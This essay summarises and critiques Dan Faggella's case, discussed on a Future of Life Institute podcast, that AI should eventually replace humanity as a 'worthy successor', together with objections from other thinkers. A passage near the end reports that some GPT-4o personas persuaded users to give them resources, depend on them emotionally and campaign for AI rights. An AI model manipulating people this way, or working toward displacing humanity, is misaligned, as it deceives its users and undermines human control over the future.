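# Gus Docker's Interview with Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI and Worthy Successors

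## The interview, the two speakers and Faggella's map of AI futures

The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* is a podcast episode, released on 3 May 2024, in which Gus Docker interviews Dan Faggella about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. At the time, Faggella ran a market research firm that studies how businesses use AI. He believes the proper aim of AGI is a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly have it direct the future of life. "Posthuman" describes a being or an era that has gone far beyond human abilities, whether or not it descends from human bodies.

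The institute divides the episode into eight chapters, from "Value differences in AI" to "Which industries are using AI?". Their subjects are these:

| Start | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| 0:00 | How people's values differ over AI |
| 12:07 | Whether humanity should build AGI in the end |
| 28:22 | What would make a successor worthy |
| 43:19 | How AI shifts power between institutions |
| 59:00 | Open-source models |
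| 1:05:07 | The forces behind progress in AI |
| 1:16:36 | The limits on that progress |
| 1:26:31 | The industries that have taken up AI |

The second and third chapters, which together last a little over half an hour, cover whether to build AGI at all and what would count as a worthy successor. The next four, about 43 minutes in total, cover power, open source, and what speeds up or slows down the technology. The episode's page has no transcript, so this account of Faggella's views relies on his own writing and on other interviews, especially *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, his interview with John Koetsier that spring on the TechFirst podcast.

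People disagree about whether AGI already exists. The reference publisher EBSCO describes it as hypothetical, while a post called *AGI is Here* argued in February 2026 that it had arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The post judged them by what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018, such as reasoning about new problems, making new plans and achieving goals. Faggella is interested in minds far more capable than any usual definition of AGI requires. He described one to Koetsier that would be as far beyond people as people are beyond earthworms.

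### Docker, Faggella and the institute

Docker hosts and directs the podcast. According to his Future of Life Institute staff profile, *Gus Docker*, he studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and is active in the Danish branch of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

Faggella came to AI through business. According to his company's biography, Emerj's *Daniel Faggella*, he became convinced at the end of 2012, while finishing a master's degree at the University of Pennsylvania, that further developments in intelligence and sentience (the capacity to have experiences, such as pleasure and pain) would come from AI and neuroscience. The biography adds that he has since worked on guiding technology and policy that "may well guide life beyond humanity". He founded Emerj in 2012 as TechEmergence,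 to study the return companies get on their AI spending. A later biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A.*, records that he sold an online self-defence training business for more than $1 million in 2017 to fund Emerj, and that he stopped running the company in 2025 and became its adviser.

Koetsier introduced Faggella as a man who had interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders, and asked what those leaders think about the future of AGI. Faggella said that when he talks to the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, they spend the hour on where AI fits into banking. Most of the executives he meets don't want to discuss posthuman futures, even those with doctorates who have watched the field closely for years. He thinks some of them find the idea too much like science fiction and others find it unbearable, because they want to believe their children will still be enjoying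 the family lake house in 25 years. The second explanation is a guess about other people's motives, and a convenient one for somebody whose view they reject. Because most executives avoid the subject, his evidence about what "AI leaders" think of it comes from a much smaller group, who had already begun to worry about AGI when he asked them.

Yoshua Bengio joined that set late. Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning, answered a poll on AI risk that Faggella ran among 30 or 40 researchers about eight or nine years before the Koetsier interview. By Faggella's account, Bengio then thought the risk not worth considering even over a hundred years. He has since publicly changed his mind, which Emerj (2024) credits to large language models such as ChatGPT. Faggella reports that the change took so long because the systems looked too stupid up close to become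 dangerous, and because Bengio had resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity.

Bengio explained this in the first episode of The Trajectory, the podcast that Faggella launched in March 2024, two months before Docker's episode. In *Welcome to The Trajectory*, Faggella set out its three questions: who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what kind of posthuman future people are or should be moving towards, and what to do about it. The first series, "AGI Destinations", was still running when Docker interviewed him. A second series, "Worthy Successor", began that July with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*. By spring 2026 the podcast had reached 53 episodes, 26 of them numbered in the successor series. Some guests plainly reject Faggella's conclusion. The first-series episode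 with the Google DeepMind researcher Dileep George, for example, is titled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor".

The Future of Life Institute is a less obvious place to find him. It describes itself as a nonprofit that works to reduce global catastrophic and existential risk from powerful technologies. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The institute makes grants, educates the public, and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. Daniel Filan (2025), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, calls it one of the oldest and most prominent organisations in its field and mentions its open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute's podcast lists the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity among its subjects. Another of Docker's guests, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI, argued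 on the podcast for a global ban on systems that could outsmart humans. In October 2026 the institute released an interview with Garrison Lovely titled "The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us".

Faggella thinks that being replaced by the right kind of machine would be a great good, whereas most people who worry about extinction see replacement by machines as the disaster. He still has common ground with the institute on what to do now. He opposes building AGI as fast as possible, and less than a month before the episode he released a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, titled "The Case for a Pause Before We Birth AGI". He had a diagram that separates this shared caution from his disagreement with most of the institute's supporters about what the caution is for.

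### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella's Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix is a three-by-three grid that sorts people by the future they want and how they would reach it. He presented it in early 2024 at a conference on beneficial AGI in Panama City, where Koetsier saw it. The hosts of the London Futurists podcast also saw it there and devoted an episode to it, *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*. The grid is meant to counter the habit of dividing everyone into "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as it can, and "doomers", who expect it to end in catastrophe. Faggella told Koetsier that these two labels produce an us-against-them quarrel and hide how varied the opinions are. He calls the matrix political because he expects a "political singularity", when the public decides that the most important question in politics is whether, and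 on what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers.

The columns, numbered 1 to 3, stand for destinations. People in the *preservation* column would forbid creating anything that comes close to exceeding humanity, whether by AI or by a brain–computer interface, much as countries forbid human cloning. People in the *progression* column would accept enhanced brains and even very strong AI as long as human identity, culture and values stay at the centre. They mostly want tool AI, which serves human purposes under human control and never replaces people. People in the *ascension* column hope that intelligence will develop far beyond humanity, as it has already developed far beyond the first living things.

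The rows, A to C, stand for methods. *Controlled* means very tight national and international regulation. Faggella calls authoritarianism the obvious risk of this method but doesn't equate the two. *Collaborative* resembles the present international order, with bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, and treaties between states. *Open* means no regulation, with everyone free to build and publish whatever they like.

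In the Koetsier interview Faggella defined the rows and columns and gave examples for only a few of the cells. The rest follow from combining the two:

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A. Controlled** | Strict law and close policing stop anyone from making a mind beyond the human | States license and supervise strong AI so that it remains a tool | A tightly governed programme works towards posthuman minds |
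| **B. Collaborative** | Nations agree by treaty not to make such minds | Nations agree on shared limits, and people use strong AI and enhancement for human ends | Nations coordinate to bring about posthuman minds with care |
| **C. Open** | People hold back by choice, and no law stops those who don't | Anyone may build and share AI tools and enhancements for human ends | Anyone may build any kind of mind, and intelligence grows in whatever direction it takes |

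Cell C1 is close to self-defeating, because it is hard to want nobody to build something while refusing to stop anyone from building it. Faggella similarly says that preservationists drift towards control, since only a strong mechanism could keep AI and brain interfaces from snowballing. A1 is therefore their natural position. Koetsier imagined its occupant as someone who fears annihilation and wants to "clamp it all down", and he put the libertarian transhumanist of cyberpunk fiction in the opposite corner, C3. Those two corners are roughly the doomer and the accelerationist of the usual argument, which leaves out the other seven cells. The least familiar of these is A3, which might suit someone who very much wants posthuman minds but trusts only a strong authority to get the first ones right.

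Koetsier objected that A1 can't work because it is too late to contain AI, and plenty of powerful AI is already open source. That is a fair worry about what is possible, but the grid shows what people want, so a person can be in A1 and still believe it is unachievable.

For example, suppose a cancer researcher wants AI to design drugs and would accept an implant that improved her memory, but would be appalled if machines ended up making humanity's decisions. She belongs in column 2, because her willingness to accept implants and strong AI rules out column 1 and her horror at machine rule rules out column 3. On method, she has always published her code and instinctively favors openness, but she worries that a freely downloadable model could help somebody make a pathogen. She would like governments to agree on limits for the strongest systems and leave the rest alone, which puts her in row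 B, and so at B2.

Changing a single belief can move her to another cell. If she comes to think that one cheating country could undo any treaty, she moves up to A2 but still wants the same future. If she comes to think that machine minds could have lives far richer than hers, and that it would be good for them eventually to take the lead, she moves across to B3 but keeps her faith in treaties. Disputes about rows are usually about how states, companies and weapons behave, while disputes about columns are mostly about what is valuable, though they also involve factual questions such as whether a machine could feel anything. Faggella told Koetsier that once someone has picked a cell, he wants the next step to be asking which beliefs about the world led them to it. He calls the grid a guide for conversation and warns against treating a cell as a lifelong identity.

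Not everyone Faggella placed on the map fits it neatly. He put Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that advanced AI can't be controlled, on the border between A1 and A2, because Yampolskiy wants stringent control to ensure that AI is a tool at most. He put Bengio "pretty squarely" at B2. By Faggella's account, Bengio leans towards openness for technology in general but has moved to coordination because he thinks open-sourcing the most powerful AI could go very badly, and he wants to keep a human core of values. But Faggella added that Bengio is open to an eventual, much more gradual ascension, so strictly Bengio might belong in column 3 with a long delay.

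Faggella's position is complicated in nearly the same way. He placed himself at B3, collaborative ascension, but immediately added that it might make sense to "hang out" at B2 for a while. When Koetsier teased him for being "pretty out there", he replied that he was not trying to rush to B3 tomorrow. The grid has no axis for time, so it places the two men a full column apart even though both want coordination now and could accept posthuman minds later. They seem to differ in how much weight they give to keeping human values at the core in the meantime, and in how eagerly they look forward to what comes after.

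He wants to stay at B2 for now because he doesn't expect a worthy successor to appear automatically. He thinks that taking the first system that looks like strong AI and running it on as many chips as possible would not reliably produce something that spreads value through the galaxy, and that an arms race makes such haste more likely. So he wants coordination and forethought first. But he describes the blooming of intelligence beyond humanity as "the great moral good", so for him B2 is a temporary stage. How long it should last depends on what would make a successor worthy.

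## Faggella's case for a worthy successor

Faggella has defined a worthy successor in two ways, and different machines would qualify under each. Sutner quotes one definition in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, an article for the technology publisher TechTarget. It describes an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". WIRED quoted the other, which is the familiar one, in a June 2025 report on a symposium Faggella held in San Francisco. Under that definition, people would "gladly prefer" that the successor, and not humanity, decide where life goes next.

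The word "subsequently" in the TechTarget version places moral value after capability, apparently as a result of it, while the test in the WIRED version is what people would choose. Suppose a fleet of self-repairing machines spreads across the galaxy and outthinks people at everything, but feels nothing. It beats humanity on capability, intelligence and survival, so on the TechTarget wording it should also have more moral value. But few people would gladly give up the future to it if they knew it had no experiences.

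A sufficiently persuasive machine could pass the preference test by talking people into preferring it, so "gladly prefer" has to mean the preference of people who know what the machine is like and whom it hasn't manipulated. Even these people would disagree, since some, like Yampolskiy, would refuse any machine. Faggella's wording doesn't specify how many people would have to gladly prefer the machine.

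### The argument from the growth of life

Faggella's reason for wanting a successor at all comes from evolution. He told Koetsier that humanity "bubbled up" from fish with legs, before that from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and before that from "wiggling amino acids or something". As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Life has risen from simple chemistry to human beings.
2. The richness of experience has risen with it, so that people get far more out of life than an amino acid does.
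3. Nothing suggests that people are the summit. Presumably there is as much richness above them as there is between them and the amino acid.
4. Richer experience and greater powers are good, whatever kind of being has them.
5. So the further growth of those powers, beyond humanity, is the great moral good.

Faggella stated the first three steps almost outright to Koetsier and took the fourth for granted. Only the fourth turns an account of the past into a claim about what people should want.

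Faggella calls the thing that grows potentia, meaning the powers by which living things persist and act. One of his essays is titled "Potentia – The Morally Worthy 'Stuff'". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held similar views and now rejects them, takes potentia to be "the spark of life". That makes it sound more mystical than it needs to, since sight, memory, language and the ability to repair a wound would all count.

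The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza held that each thing strives to persevere in its own being, and he called this striving *conatus*. In *Conatus as Viability*, Yamaki and Churiki (2026) express it mathematically as the condition E[dP/dt] ≥ 0, where P(x, t) is the power to persist of a system in state x at time t. This means that, on average, the system's power to persist must not fall. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this condition, and so does a person who learns a trade.

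Spinoza supports Faggella less than the borrowed word suggests. Conatus is each thing's striving to continue as itself, and the inequality gives no system a reason to make way for another with a larger P. To reach his conclusion, Faggella has to add up potentia across the whole universe and treat its growth as good no matter who has it. It is also doubtful that Spinoza thought greater power made a thing better in any deep sense. Moauro argues in *The Limits of Spinoza's Perfectionism* that Spinoza rejected theories that ground good and evil in a real property of perfection. Spinoza believed that everything happens by necessity and, on Moauro's reading, concluded that ethical judgments of things as more or less perfect are fictions. If Moauro is right, Faggella has borrowed a description of how living things behave and must supply the moral claim himself.

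Leaving Spinoza aside, the rise of life is real if it means that the most complex organisms have become more complex. But most living things are still microbes, and an increase in maximum complexity doesn't prove that life has a direction. Two guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, took opposite sides on this within two weeks of each other in early 2026. The futurist John Smart argued that intelligence passes through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital minds, which would make AGI the next stage. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, argued that weather systems and geological processes may perform computations as sophisticated as those of the human mind. If so, there may be no scale on which a successor would rank higher than humans. He also suggested that ideas such as goodness and moral progress may not apply outside the present human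 context, which would undercut the fourth step as well.

The comparison with amino acids is weak evidence that experience keeps getting richer. As far as anyone knows, an amino acid experiences nothing, so comparing it with a person shows only that experience arose at some point, which doesn't establish a trend. Comparing a worm, a mouse, a chimpanzee and a human would be better, but there is no agreed measure of richness, and all of these animals have nervous systems, so any trend among them might not carry over to silicon.

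The claim that humans aren't the best possible minds is easier to accept. In his Trajectory episode, the consciousness researcher Michael Johnson described human experience as one tiny corner of a vast space of possible minds. But a space that large presumably contains dull, miserable and empty minds as well as splendid ones, so a successor wouldn't necessarily be better than us.

Faggella argues that we are glad evolution didn't stop at fish, because our lives have more in them than a fish's. If that gladness is reasonable, it seems arbitrary to want the process to stop with us. This is a better argument than saying life should keep growing because it always has, and I think it is the most persuasive part of his case, but it proves less than he needs. A man may be glad that his grandparents emigrated, since he wouldn't exist otherwise, without concluding that he should emigrate too.

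History is also weak evidence that older forms of life must disappear. Faggella told Koetsier that he suspects everything before us has "attenuated", his usual word for fading out, and that we must as well. Many species have died out, but new forms of life have often joined older ones without replacing them. Bacteria still flourish, and every cell contains amino acids. At most, the growth of life supports adding greater minds to the world, and Faggella needs a further argument for replacing people with them.

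### Consciousness and autopoiesis

Faggella requires a worthy successor to have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis, according to WIRED's report on the San Francisco symposium. Consciousness here means roughly the same as sentience. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or "self-making", for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Faggella uses it more broadly, for open-ended self-creation in which a mind keeps developing new powers and new kinds of experience.

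These traits correct the definition that TechTarget quoted. The unfeeling fleet fails because it isn't conscious. A mind that relived one perfect afternoon forever would be conscious but would also fail, because it would never create anything new. Faggella lists consciousness as a separate requirement, which in effect concedes that capability alone doesn't bring moral value. Even if builders hope that any sufficiently intelligent system will be conscious, they may not be able to tell from conversation whether a machine is worthy. The philosopher Susan Schneider, another guest on The Trajectory, warned that fluent chatbots can convincingly mimic consciousness without being conscious.

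Faggella's whole moral case depends on the successor being conscious, but in 2024 he had only a tentative idea of how that might come about. He told Koetsier that AI may develop partly through brain–computer interfaces, which bring machines closer to living neurons, and that this closeness might help to ensure that the result was "maybe in some degree conscious or sentient".

Some of his later guests on The Trajectory doubt that software could have either trait. The philosopher David Pearce calls "digital mind" an oxymoron. He thinks animal nervous systems are special because of phenomenal binding, the joining of separate sensations into one experience. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman argues that living things build themselves out of matter, while computers only move symbols. This would rule out autopoiesis for a program on a chip, though perhaps not for a robot that builds itself.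 If Pearce is right, AGI on digital computers could never be a worthy successor, however capable it became, and handing the future to it would be a mistake by Faggella's standard.

The two traits would not make a mind good, either. A conscious, self-creating intelligence could be cruel or suffer terribly. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who used to run a British government programme on mathematically verifiable AI, told Faggella in August 2026 that the essential trait is wisdom, and that intelligence, sentience and survival cannot replace it. By wisdom he means grasping facts about what ought to be, as knowledge means grasping facts about what is. Faggella's traits are better understood as minimum requirements, and one would still have to ask what people would gladly prefer in order to rule out monstrous minds that meet them.

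Faggella says the first strong AI will not automatically be worthy. If moral value followed from capability, whichever AGI won the race would become worthy once it was strong enough, and there would be no reason to wait. So the "subsequently" in his definition can't mean "automatically". On a weaker reading, which fits his other views better, greater capability makes greater value possible, but somebody still has to ensure that it is realized. Evolution offers little reassurance, because life had nearly four billion years and countless dead ends in which to produce people, whereas a single powerful AI might settle the outcome in one attempt.

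### What people could hope for

Faggella's forecast for humanity is bleak even if the successor is worthy. In the TechTarget interview, he said humanity would most likely fade out not long after AGI arrived. He doubts people will have much control over how that happens, but thinks they could try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out", as Sutner reports. He wants the "torch of life" to survive, carried by a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

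This forecast is separate from Faggella's moral argument about the growth of life, and a person could accept either without the other. Together they give him a practical case that if something is going to replace us anyway, we should make sure it deserves to. Someone who thinks humanity can keep control of AI would reject the forecast and would have to be persuaded by the moral argument alone.

Koetsier asked whether he would upload his mind or have his brain wired for more memory and speed. Faggella called merging with AI a "sparkling and lovely vision", but he doesn't expect it to keep anyone relevant. He suspects people believe in it because they need to feel special to face what is coming. He pointed out that we don't let goldfinches or roly-poly bugs set policy on criminal law or sewers, and said he couldn't see what his own intelligence would add to planet-sized computers a billion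 times his superior. He thinks implants may help to create AGI, and he would like to be part of that, but he sees few good ways for people to matter once AGI exists.

At most, Faggella hopes the successor will be charitable to humans. It might upload each person's consciousness into a "sugar cube" of quantum computing and simulate a trillion years of posthuman bliss in perhaps six hours, or about 46 million years per second. His examples of this bliss include falling in love, eating ice cream and being Shakespeare writing his best sonnet, all multiplied by a thousand in ways we have no words for. He said the simulation would last until the successor decided to do something "actually productive" with the computing power.

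That last remark shows that Faggella isn't simply out to maximize pleasure, since anyone who was would consider a trillion years of bliss extremely productive. In his terms, the people in the cubes would be conscious but would no longer be adding new powers to the universe, so he treats their happiness as a parting gift. If each cube were a centimetre on a side, cubes for everyone alive would fill a little over three Olympic swimming pools. A successor with planets' worth of computers could presumably spare that much, so whether people got their bliss would depend mostly on whether it cared about them, which consciousness and autopoiesis don't guarantee.

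Koetsier would rather accept some augmentation but keep his individuality and spend his time exploring, like the ageless people in Poul Anderson's novel *The Boat of a Million Years*, who take a spaceship away from a world that has outgrown them.

### The idea after the interview

The Trajectory's Worthy Successor series opened with *Nick Bostrom* (2024), twelve weeks after Docker's episode, and reached its thirty-fourth instalment, with David Pearce, on 25 September 2026. Many of the guests have answered Faggella's question in ways he might not have chosen. The British astronomer Martin Rees would have people step aside if the machines are conscious. In Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher would prefer the successor to be a wiser civilization that uses AI. Weaver Weinbaum, an independent researcher, came closer to Faggella's autopoiesis when he argued that an intelligence should expand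 the range of possible goals and values, not just pursue those it starts with.

Faggella also presented the idea to live audiences. After the San Francisco symposium in June 2025, he held an invitation-only one at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. When the former congressman Brad Carson argued there for AI as a tool, Faggella told him that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

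People who attend such events have come to be called "successionists". Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. In *AI After Us*, a conversation with Faggella recorded on 7 January, the writer Robert Wright (2026) spent about six minutes on whether the word applies to Faggella. By that definition it clearly does, since Faggella thinks replacement by the right AI would be the great moral good. Under a stricter definition that Torres (2026) quotes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, successionists also think it wrong to restrain AI or align it with human values, and would hand over the world even if humanity went extinct. Faggella fits this definition less well. He accepts the handover, but only to a worthy successor, and he wants coordination and delay first.

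Torres objects to the label because it draws attention away from a larger group in Silicon Valley. People in that group also want posthumans to replace our species, but they expect to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Unlike them, Faggella has doubts about merging and doesn't expect to become the successor himself.

His position seems to have changed little between the two interviews. The conversation with Wright still covers the two traits of a worthy successor and "succession scenarios to avoid", so he was still separating good replacements from bad ones. His emphasis has shifted, though. By September 2026 he had released seven episodes of a newer series, "Stewarding the Flame", about what living things have that non-living things lack. When he interviewed Davidad for The Trajectory, they discussed whether people should be "steward of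 the flame" or "ward of the cosmos". A ward sounds much like the person in the sugar cube, but a steward still has work to do, which is a larger role than Faggella gave people in 2024.

One guest on Faggella's new series, the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, fears something very close to what Faggella hopes for. Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major transitions in evolution, argues that the real danger of advanced AI is its evolvability, and that superintelligence and consciousness are lesser worries. Faggella believes a worthy successor must have autopoiesis, by which he means something close to a machine's ability to keep remaking itself without limit.

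## Objections to replacing humanity, and the replies

Docker, who hosts the Future of Life Institute's podcast, was a guest on the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope podcast, where he compared the technological gap between now and the far future to the gap between the Stone Age and today. He looked forward to technologies for exploring consciousness and having more varied experiences. He also expected mental health to improve greatly, with people easily managing and enhancing their own well-being. Faggella wants new kinds of experience too, but he expects the best of them to belong to something other than people. Many of his critics think people may reasonably object to that, however good the experiences are.

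### Preferring one's own kind

Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control advanced AI. This is a claim about engineering, and a good enough engineer might one day prove him wrong, so anyone who would reject even a safe and worthy successor needs a different argument.

Nina Panickssery objects to replacing humanity in *Why I am not a successionist* because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she wouldn't sterilize or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She doesn't expect strangers to share her preference for her family, but she does expect most people to want the right to prefer their own, and to want the human species to continue.

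The usual reply is that people have defended many ugly preferences this way. Panickssery calls her preference hardwired, and one commenter answered that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Google co-founder Larry Page made a similar complaint in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over, according to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026).

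But people don't condemn all partiality. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter, though she may not steal another child's kidney for her. By the same standard, a preference for humanity wouldn't excuse cruelty to a conscious machine that already exists. Declining to build the machine is different, because it leaves nobody worse off unless beings who don't exist yet have a claim to be created. Few people believe that a childless couple has wronged the children they never had. Faggella could answer that the couple gives up two or three lives while humanity would be giving up galaxies of them, so the numbers should matter. That answer has force, but it relies on his premise, which Panickssery doesn't accept, that the growth of life's powers is good no matter who has them.

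She would accept posthumans who came about through very gradual improvement, with each generation endorsing the next and giving rise to it, as happened between our ape ancestors and us. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. Some people asked her whether she would also accept a very fast simulation of the gradual process, in which her uploaded family evolved inside a computer until their descendants came out to repopulate the world. She said she might, if the simulation had no bugs and everyone in it lived a full life, because she values her children apart from their capacity to produce grandchildren.

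This is a problem for Faggella's argument from evolution. People descended from fish through generations of parents and offspring, so someone can be glad of that process, want it to continue, and still consistently reject a machine that engineers build separately. But it's doubtful how much descent can matter over very long periods, because a descendant a million years from now might have less in common with Panickssery than a machine that learned from human books would.

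Panickssery and Faggella differ less in practice than in their moral views. Panickssery says that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. But she thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low, whereas Faggella expects humanity to fade out soon after AGI arrives. If she shared his forecast, she would support much of his project but still regret the need for it.

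Samuel goes further than Panickssery and questions the ranking itself. When successionists say that a more valuable species could replace us, she asks who it would be more valuable to, since she thinks value is always value to someone. Her argument is a good reason to distrust claims about what the universe wants. But it doesn't refute the case for a conscious successor, because that successor would also be someone, and its life would be valuable to it.

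### Judging a machine before it takes power

The astronomer Martin Rees would have people step aside if the machines are conscious, but nobody knows how to check whether they are. Susan Schneider warned that a chatbot's fluent talk about its feelings is poor evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from human writing about pain, love and boredom.

To get around this, Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed isolating an AI from what people say about consciousness, then seeing whether it comes up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. If it did so unprompted, that would be stronger evidence of consciousness than the same ideas from a chatbot trained on writing about them. But it would be very hard to remove every mention of inner life from a modern model's training data. A failure wouldn't prove much either, since a dog would fail and most people think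 dogs have feelings.

Examining the machine's internal structure avoids the problem of imitation but requires a theory of which structures produce experience. On David Pearce's theory, no ordinary digital computer could pass this test. Someone who thinks the right pattern of information processing is enough for experience might conclude that the same computer passes, so the two could inspect every circuit and still disagree.

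People might also judge a successor by their own reactions to it, an appealing test that a manipulative machine could easily pass. One commenter on Panickssery's post would want to meet any proposed successor and feel the kind of joy he gets from watching a child play and learn. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He points out that some personas of GPT-4o, now an old model, had already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He expects later systems to be better at manipulating people.

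How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether people could take the decision back. Suppose there is a probability p that a particular machine is worthy, that a worthy machine would create value V, and that an unworthy one would create nothing. Suppose also, as Faggella might, that V is so large that the value of a purely human future hardly counts beside it. Handing over power immediately is then worth pV on average. The alternative is to wait for a reliable test, reject the machine if it fails, and build another. This is worth (1 − r)V, where r is the chance that some disaster ends the whole effort during the wait. Waiting is better whenever

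r < 1 − p.

So someone who is 80% sure that the machine is worthy should still wait, unless the chance of disaster in the meantime is above 20%. If a successor could flourish for ten billion years, a thousand-year wait would use up only one ten-millionth of that time. Assuming that an unworthy machine creates nothing of value is also optimistic, because a machine civilization full of suffering would be worse than nothing.

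This calculation favors waiting even though it gives human survival no weight. Anyone who wants a quick handover has to argue either that the wait would be very dangerous, perhaps because of war or an engineered plague, or that no reliable test will ever exist. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since philosophers have made little progress towards agreement about consciousness. If no test ever comes, waiting still greatly benefits people who want to stay alive, but it gains nothing for someone who cares only about V.

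### Ants without instincts

A machine could be conscious and well-meaning and still not last. In a thought experiment from the forum LessWrong, every ant is replaced with an improved one that has an ant's body and roughly a pigeon's intelligence, but lacks the instincts to dig a nest, lay scent trails to food, sting predators or look after the young. The new ants would soon die out, because even a pigeon's intelligence isn't enough to work out that a colony needs these things. Since none of the old ants would remain, there would then be no ants at all.

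The worry is that people resemble the old ants. Evolution may have given us traits that keep a civilization going but that nobody has identified, so we wouldn't know to build them into a successor. One such trait may be the right amount of change between generations. A machine too cautious about modifying itself might get stuck forever, while one too eager might gradually lose whatever had made it good.

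This example depends largely on the pigeon's limited intelligence. People can study ants in a way a pigeon can't, and a biologist could write down most of what a colony needs. A successor far more intelligent than people should likewise be able to study human civilization and copy whatever it found useful. The reply is that a machine would have to want to copy those traits, and it might not see its lack of them as a problem, since something that never wants to change won't see stagnation as a defect.

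The thought experiment's author also appeals to the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. On this view, humanity has billions of years of successful self-improvement behind it, counting from the first living things, and AI has hardly any. But the comparison depends on whether one counts life as a whole, which is about four billion years old, or *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old. Most species that ever lived have died out. It's also unclear why the same history shouldn't count partly in favor of an AI that people built and taught.

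Faggella's definition covers part of this, since he requires a successor to survive better than humanity does. The ant example is therefore a stronger objection to his method than to his ideal. Nobody would replace all the ants before trying the new kind in a few colonies. The equivalent test for AI would be to let a machine society mine its own ore, make its own chips and repair its own power stations for a few centuries while people lived elsewhere. Humanity could then survive a mistake, but people and machines would already be sharing the world, so it might no longer be clear why people had to be replaced.

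### Tools, shares and consent

Brad Carson told Faggella's New York symposium that there is an option "where AI is just a tool for us". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a more technical case in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that designs proteins may be very good at that task, but it doesn't run a company or make its own plans. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful systems that don't combine all three properties, which he believes would deliver most of what people hope to get from AGI.

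According to Vox, Faggella told the same symposium that people could either tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask the cosmic questions. But Carson and Aguirre don't have to argue that the tie should be eternal. People could keep AI as a tool for 200 years and still build a successor afterwards, but they probably couldn't take the world back once they had handed it over. Tool AI fits well with Faggella's wish to delay, though it is less attractive to anyone who thinks competitors will add the missing autonomy as soon as it is profitable.

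Another possibility is to build the greater minds and keep some room for people. A commenter on Panickssery's post proposed a trade between "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who is impartial and doesn't care what minds are made of. Mandy would get everything within a billion light-years, and Gavin would get everything from there out to 45 billion light-years. If we treat the whole region as a sphere, Mandy gets about one part in 91,000 of the volume. Another commenter doubted that Mandy cares about anything outside the solar system.

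Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman make a similar point in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They imagine digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. They compare giving these minds everything, giving people everything, and giving the minds 99.99% and people 0.01%. For someone who simply adds up well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the first. They suggest it might also be more than 90% as good as the second by ordinary human standards, because a civilization with such minds would be so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous.

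If that is even roughly right, replacing people would add almost nothing to the total, and the case for a successor gives no reason to want people gone. Such a bargain is weak because it depends on the stronger side keeping it. It also can't settle disagreements about how others should live. As another commenter on Panickssery's post put it, filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for filling another with factory farms.

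The objection about consent is even harder to answer. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel over drinks after the symposium that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. He can accept that only for himself. A majority vote would let 51% of people give up the lives of the other 49%, and requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a succession would mainly come about through force or trickery, and that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later. A successionist can reply that refusing a successor also makes a choice for later generations. That is true, but those generations could reverse the choice.

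Humanity could be replaced peacefully if people voluntarily stopped having biological children, but even this could become coercive. One commenter thought Panickssery had reason to fear that most people, after reflection, might come to see having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse and forbid it.

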